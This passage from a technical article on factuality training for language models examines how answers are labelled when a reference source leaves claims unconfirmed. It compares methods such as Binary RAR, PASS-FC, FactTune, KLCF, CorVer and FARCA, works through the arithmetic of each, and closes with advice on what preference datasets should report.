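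The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. A checklist score, which measures how much of the important content an answer includes, fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The losses were larger for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and its checklist score fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Early in training, its answers shrank so sharply that Wang and colleagues penalized any that were too short to judge.

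The strict reward also cut Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%, whereas Binary RAR slightly raised the same model's AlpacaEval score. This contrast suggests that the rule matters a great deal when an answer can lose its whole reward over a single claim. If an answer makes 20 true claims and the checker has an independent 90% chance of confirming each one, the answer would pass the strict test only 12% of the time but would always pass the contradiction-only test. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different training prompts, evidence and quality tests. Binary RAR also cut the number of claims in biographies by more than half, so the strict rule can't be the only cause of shorter answers.

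Wang and colleagues countered the shortening by adding the checklist score and a small bonus for relevance to the reward for support. Qwen3-4B then wrote 24.9 claims per answer, and its checklist score rose to 0.50. The share of fully supported answers fell back to 27%, still above the untrained model's 21%. When the checklist score was the only reward, the model wrote 36.0 claims per answer, and only 10% of its answers were fully supported.

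A separate comparison casts doubt on how large the difference between Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward is. *Only Say What You Know* describes training five models with each reward, as baselines for another method. The table shows the average supported share on five sets of prompts.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
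| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The two rewards are never more than 2.4 points apart, and neither is consistently better. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's supported share was 30.7% before training and just under 30% after training with either reward. For the same model, Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 48.3% with the VeriScore reward and to 54.2% with Binary RAR. Researchers tend to tune baselines less carefully than their own method, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The VeriScore reward in this comparison also included terms for detail and relevance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either.

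For preference pairs, there is no direct evidence about the rule. Chen and colleagues didn't run DPO with Binary RAR's labels, because answers to the same prompt often get the same score and can't form a pair. None of these training experiments changes only the reference source. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia, they rescored models they had already trained. A developer could test both questions with a fairly small experiment by sampling one set of answers, labeling it under two rules or from two sources, and running DPO once on each set of labels.

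## How can labels be made less dependent on one source?

A developer can search more sources, drop pairs of answers whose ranking is in doubt, estimate how many unconfirmed claims are true, or score claims by something other than retrieved text. Any of these may improve the average label, but they have different effects on labels for obscure subjects, where a single source leaves the most claims unconfirmed.

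### Adding a second source

The simplest remedy is to search a second source only for claims that the first one didn't settle. This avoids pooling all the evidence, which can backfire. In Stammbach and colleagues' test, text from Google displaced the right medical abstract.

How much a second source adds depends on the first. In Amatya and colleagues' biographies, web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Adding web search to Wikipedia would therefore raise the number of supported claims in a biography from 5.5 to about 12.5 out of 28, while adding Wikipedia to web search would raise it only from 12 to about 12.5. For the most obscure subjects, both sources may lack evidence. About 12% of the subjects sampled at random for *LLMPEDIA* had no usable evidence in Wikipedia or on the selected websites.

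A second search also increases the chance of wrongly supporting a false claim. Suppose each search independently finds support for 40% of the true claims about an obscure person and 5% of the false ones. With two searches, these figures rise to 64% and almost 10%. If one search finds support for 90% of the true claims about a famous person, two would find support for 99%, so the gap between the two people would narrow from 50 points to 35. In practice, it would probably narrow less, because a person missing from one source is more likely to be missing from the other.

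### Searching in other languages

The second source can also be the web in another language. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a checker that gives each claim a date and short descriptions of the people and places it names. It then searches Google and labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. If the claim is not labeled supported, the checker can search again, adding up to two languages. It may choose the language of the country the claim is about, the language of the claim's origin, or a widely used language such as Spanish.

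By default, PASS-FC added a language in only 5% of cases. When Zhuang forced it to add one every second round, its average F1 on five sets of English claims rose from 74.0 to 75.5, and its running time increased by about 10%.

Results for claims in other languages were uneven. Zhuang tested 100 claims, half of them true, in each of ten languages, and could add English as one of the extra languages. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five languages and for all ten together.

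| Language of the claims | No added languages | Added languages allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 62 | 69 |
| Turkish | 56 | 60 |
| Portuguese | 64 | 66 |
| Romanian | 51 | 50 |
| Serbian | 49 | 49 |
| All ten | 60.5 | 61.9 |

With 100 claims per language, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. But Serbian and Romanian, two of the languages with the lowest scores, showed no gain.

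In one of Zhuang's examples, searching in a second language changed the verdict. The checker was given the claim that covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people by October 30, 2020. An English search returned a US count of 219,660 from two days earlier, so the checker marked the claim as contradicted. A Spanish search then found a CNN report of at least 226,711 deaths, and the checker changed its verdict to supported. The new evidence only partly explains the change, because the checker also mistakenly treated 222,625 as more than 225,000 in its written reasoning.

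PASS-FC searches again when a claim fails, but not after a "supported" verdict, so a claim that sources disagree about can pass as soon as one search finds support. A developer who wants to treat wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims equally would also need to recheck some supported claims.

### Keeping only pairs whose order is certain

A developer can also drop any pair whose order depends on the unconfirmed claims. This test is derived from the scoring formula and is not a published method.

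If an answer has n claims, of which s are supported and u are unconfirmed, the share that are true is between s/n, if every unconfirmed claim is false, and (s+u)/n, if every one is true. The economist Charles Manski is known for bounds of this kind on missing data. If 50 of 100 people in a survey say they have a job, 20 say they don't and 30 never reply, then between 50% and 80% of them have jobs. The range is as wide as the share of people who didn't reply or, for an AI answer, the share of claims that are unconfirmed.

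| Pair | Supported | Contradicted | Unconfirmed | Possible true share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 8 | 1 | 11 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| Answer B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Answer C | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Answer D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

Answers A and B are the two biographies whose order changed with the scoring rule. Their ranges overlap, so the developer drops the pair. C is more accurate than D even if all of C's unconfirmed claims are false and all of D's are true, so the developer keeps that pair.

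A milder test gives the unconfirmed claims in both answers the same credit k, and an answer passes if it scores higher than the other at every k from 0 to 1. An answer with 9 supported, 1 contradicted and 5 unconfirmed claims passes against one with 6, 3 and 3, because a larger share of its claims is supported (0.60 against 0.50) and a smaller share is contradicted (0.07 against 0.25). It passes even though the two answers' score ranges overlap, at 0.60 to 0.93 and 0.50 to 0.75. The test is reliable only if the unconfirmed claims in both answers are equally likely to be true, which may not hold when one answer is harder to check.

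The strict test removes the errors that unequal coverage causes. In the earlier example, a biography that was 90% true lost to one that was 70% true. Their expected ranges, 0.45 to 0.99 and 0.63 to 0.97, overlap, so the developer would drop the pair instead of training on the wrong label.

But the strict test also drops most other pairs. Two ranges don't overlap only if

winner's supported share + loser's contradicted share > 1

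On average, the winner's supported share can't exceed the coverage c, and the loser's contradicted share can't exceed d, the chance that the source contradicts a false claim. Long answers will therefore rarely pass unless c + d is above 1. The rough estimates for web search were 0.70 and 0.13, which total only 0.83, so even an entirely true answer would usually fail to beat an entirely false one. For the rumors that Niwa and colleagues studied, the same rough method gives about 0.74 and 0.51, so some pairs would pass. For an obscure person with coverage of 0.4, d would have to be above 0.6, but sources seldom contradict that large a share of false claims even about famous people.

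The milder test also drops more pairs about obscure subjects, because at k = 1 only a contradiction can separate the answers. Suppose two answers make 20 claims each and have eight false claims between them. If the source contradicts each false claim with a probability of 0.4, the chance that it contradicts none of them is 2%. If the probability is 0.05, the chance is 66%, and all those pairs tie at k = 1. A developer can drop the ties and lose about two thirds of these pairs, or break them by the supported share, which again counts unconfirmed claims as false.

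Both tests also rely on the "contradicted" verdicts being right, because a wrong one can make an uncertain pair look certain. A human annotator for *LLMPEDIA* reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind, based on Wikipedia evidence, and judged only 24 of all the claims to be contradicted, so the annotator must have overturned at least nine of the 33 "contradicted" verdicts.

Dropping a pair does less harm than training on a wrong label. But if most of the dropped pairs are about obscure subjects, the model's answers about those subjects will depend on what it learned from famous ones.

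### Estimating the credit by hand

A developer who wants to keep more pairs can have people investigate a sample of the unconfirmed claims and set k to the share they find true. If 60 of 100 are true, A scores 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.73 and B scores 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.72, so A narrowly wins.

A sample of 100 is too small to be sure of that result. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, and B wins if it is below 57%. Ruling that out would take more than 1,000 checked claims. Most pairs are not so close, and a rough value of k will order many of them correctly.

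A developer can't just borrow the rate from another project. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B and grouped them by how often each sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. Only 24% of the sentences with no such appearances were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20. With k = 0.24, B clearly beats A, 0.65 to 0.53, whereas the 57% in *FactBench* made the two answers almost equal. These rates come from different models and searches, and sentences with no matches in Wikipedia are only roughly equivalent to unconfirmed claims.

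The developer should also sample each type of subject separately, because unconfirmed claims are more likely to be true for subjects that the reference source covers less. Separate values for each type help most with methods that use one cutoff for every prompt.

They help less with preference pairs, because both answers in a pair are about the same subject and so get the same k, even if one contains careful details from specialist books and the other contains invented anecdotes. To separate these, the developer would also need to estimate k for each kind of claim, such as dates, jobs or family stories. If 30% of unconfirmed claims of the kinds in A were true, and 80% of those of the kinds in B, B would score higher, by 0.76 to 0.57.

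The people checking the claims need better sources than the software had, or they will only repeat its results. Even with better sources, they won't be able to settle every claim. If they find 40 true and 25 false but can't settle another 35, the true share, k, could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.75. This range will probably be widest for the subjects that most need an estimate. The developer should also repeat the check during training, because as a model learns to leave out its guesses, a larger share of its unconfirmed claims will be true.

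### Using the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues' other version of FactTune makes labels without a reference source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The wording has to be precise, because some answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could name a sport. Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and the software groups matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response whose claims have the higher average score becomes the preferred one.

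This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether the claim agrees with its usual answer. If 19 of the model's 20 answers are "cello", the question scores 0.95, even when the claim being checked is that Ma plays the flute. The method therefore favors answers on topics where the model is consistent, and some false claims can score well.

The table shows the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer after training Llama-2-7B, measured with FActScore against Wikipedia. "Before DPO" is the model after ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers.

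| Labels | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| From Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| From confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In biographies, confidence labels removed as many errors as Wikipedia labels did, but only the Wikipedia labels increased the number of correct claims. The confidence labels did worse on medical questions, where they raised the older Llama-1's accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The comparison favors the Wikipedia labels because FActScore both produced them and scored the results.

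Every subject in the test had a Wikipedia page, so the results don't show whether confidence works for people and conditions that Wikipedia omits. Those are the cases where a developer would most want to use it.

A model's confidence may not make up for gaps in a reference source. Models recall rare facts less reliably, so a true but little-known detail may appear in only 8 of 20 answers and score 0.4, while a popular myth may appear in 18 and score 0.9. A model can also repeat the same guess. If asked where an obscure Hungarian painter was born, it might say Budapest every time because that is the most likely city. A rare fact that the model knows well can score high even when no search can find it, but confidence is generally likely to be low for the same subjects that reference sources cover poorly.

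Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, KLCF, combines the model's knowledge with a source. Gaps in Wikipedia still affect the reward because the researchers built the method's checklists and small truth model from Wikipedia verdicts before training, which they describe as free of external retrieval.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision are measured on LongWiki, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia. Precision here means the supported share of claims, and recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1.

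| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Mainly FActScore | 54.8% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| KLCF with only the small truth model for facts | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The checklist prevented the loss of detail. With only the small truth model judging facts, the answers were more accurate but contained far fewer supported claims. The checklist can't help as much with obscure subjects, because it includes only facts that the untrained model stated and Wikipedia supported, and there may be very few of these.

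Li and colleagues also used both kinds of score to make DPO pairs for another 14-billion-parameter model. Its FActScore rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with pairs chosen by FActScore and to 54.9% with pairs chosen by KLCF. On a separate set of factual prompts, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 47% of comparisons with FActScore pairs and 57% with KLCF pairs. KLCF also rewards detail and general quality, so the improvement doesn't show that KLCF handles unconfirmed claims better. Li and colleagues report no results by popularity. They acknowledge that using the model's own knowledge as the boundary could reinforce its mistakes.

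### Counting how often names appear together

Fan and colleagues' training method, CorVer, uses Wikipedia to count word matches, without checking what the articles state. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence in an answer, and software counts how often their main words appear near each other anywhere in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The sentence gets −0.2 points for no matches, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. It also gets 0 if the software can't form a usable query.

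CorVer searches all of Wikipedia, so it can find evidence in other articles that FActScore can miss. But it still depends on Wikipedia's coverage, because it gives the lowest reward to sentences with no matches, and 24% of those were correct in the hand check. CorVer would also deduct 0.1 points for a fact that Wikipedia states clearly but only once, while FActScore would count it as supported.

The counts are also an imprecise measure of truth. One model answer described the Philadelphia Flyers' win over the Buffalo Sabres in hockey's 1975 Stanley Cup final but gave the wrong date for the deciding game. The sentence still earned +0.1 because "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres" matched 16,484 times. Another answer twice named the Kingdome in Seattle as the site of the 1989 college basketball final. One wording matched 542 times and earned +0.1, while the other matched ten times and earned nothing.

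CorVer still improved accuracy on obscure subjects. Across six models, the share of PopQA questions answered correctly rose by 7.0 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 points for the most popular quarter. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, with increases of 1.5 and 7.3 points respectively.

Much of the protection for obscure subjects probably comes from another part of the reward. The training questions have known answers, and the model gets 2 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. A correct answer about an obscure person therefore gains far more points than it loses for missing matches. Biographies and other open-ended answers have no answer key, so using counts alone would penalize rare facts in them. The counts did help overall. For Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA accuracy was 18.5% before training, 20.1% after training without the counts and 26.3% with them. Fan and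 colleagues don't split this comparison by popularity, so we can't tell whether the counts helped or hurt on the most obscure subjects.

They also varied only the penalty for a sentence with no matches. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 65.2% with a penalty of 0.1, 66.2% with 0.2, 62.3% with 0.5 and 62.8% with 1.0. A mild penalty for missing evidence worked better than a severe one. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the best penalty could be different for long answers.

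### Giving unreliable verdicts less weight

FARCA, Xie and colleagues' method for training a model's written reasoning, gives a verdict less weight if the score hardly changes when the checker loses its most relevant sentence of evidence. If the score changes by Δ on the scale from −1 to 1, the verdict's weight is

w = σ((Δ − 0.16)/0.2)

where σ is the same function as in DPO. If the score doesn't change at all, w is about 0.31. A mistaken −1 for an unconfirmed claim then counts as −0.31.

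FARCA also changes how strongly training encourages the words that state the claim. Suppose the answer's overall quality would encourage those words by one unit. At full weight, a −1 verdict would instead discourage them by one unit. At a weight of 0.31, the result is 0.69 − 0.31 = +0.38, so the model still becomes slightly more likely to write them.

This weighting reduces the penalty for a rare fact but doesn't reward it. It also lowers the credit for some well-documented facts. If three sentences in the evidence state the same fact, removing one may hardly change the score, so the correct verdict looks unreliable.

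The weighting had a modest effect. When Xie and colleagues set every weight to 1, Qwen2.5-3B's average score on four tests of hallucination fell from 25.4 to 24.4. They supplied Wikipedia passages with each training question, so the software didn't have to find the evidence, and the method hasn't been tested with the failed searches that cause much of the trouble with obscure subjects. They also don't report results by the popularity of the subject.

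### What a dataset should report

Even with these remedies, people who use a dataset still need to know how its labels were produced. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source affected scores more than any of the training methods they compared. A developer who publishes preference pairs should therefore name the source, describe the search and give the date of both.

The correct verdict on a claim can depend on the date. One of Zhuang's test claims, dated July 2023, was that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. It was false at that time, when there were 93, but true by April 2024. When Zhuang ran the checker without the claims' dates, average accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.1%.

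The dataset should give all three counts for each answer. Anyone who knows the counts for A and B can relabel the pair with a different k or apply the all-credits test. They can do neither with only the supported shares, 0.40 and 0.60. Including the verdict on each claim is even more useful, because other developers can then recheck the unconfirmed claims against another source.

*LLMPEDIA* is a good example of this kind of reporting because it gives the supported, contradicted and unconfirmed shares separately and releases its prompts, articles and verdicts. It also warns in its ethics statement that a claim without sufficient evidence isn't necessarily false, and that even a perfect score covers only about ten sampled claims per article.

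The developer should also publish the prompts they discarded, with the reason for each. Otherwise, a dataset can appear to have few unconfirmed claims because a filter removed the subjects that had the most. The developer should count the discarded prompts by type of subject, such as people with and without a Wikipedia article.

Results for the trained model should be broken down the same way and include the number of claims as well as the share that are supported. If the supported share rises for obscure people while the number of supported claims falls, the model may have stopped stating true facts that the source doesn't contain. Checking the claims it no longer makes by hand would show how many were true.
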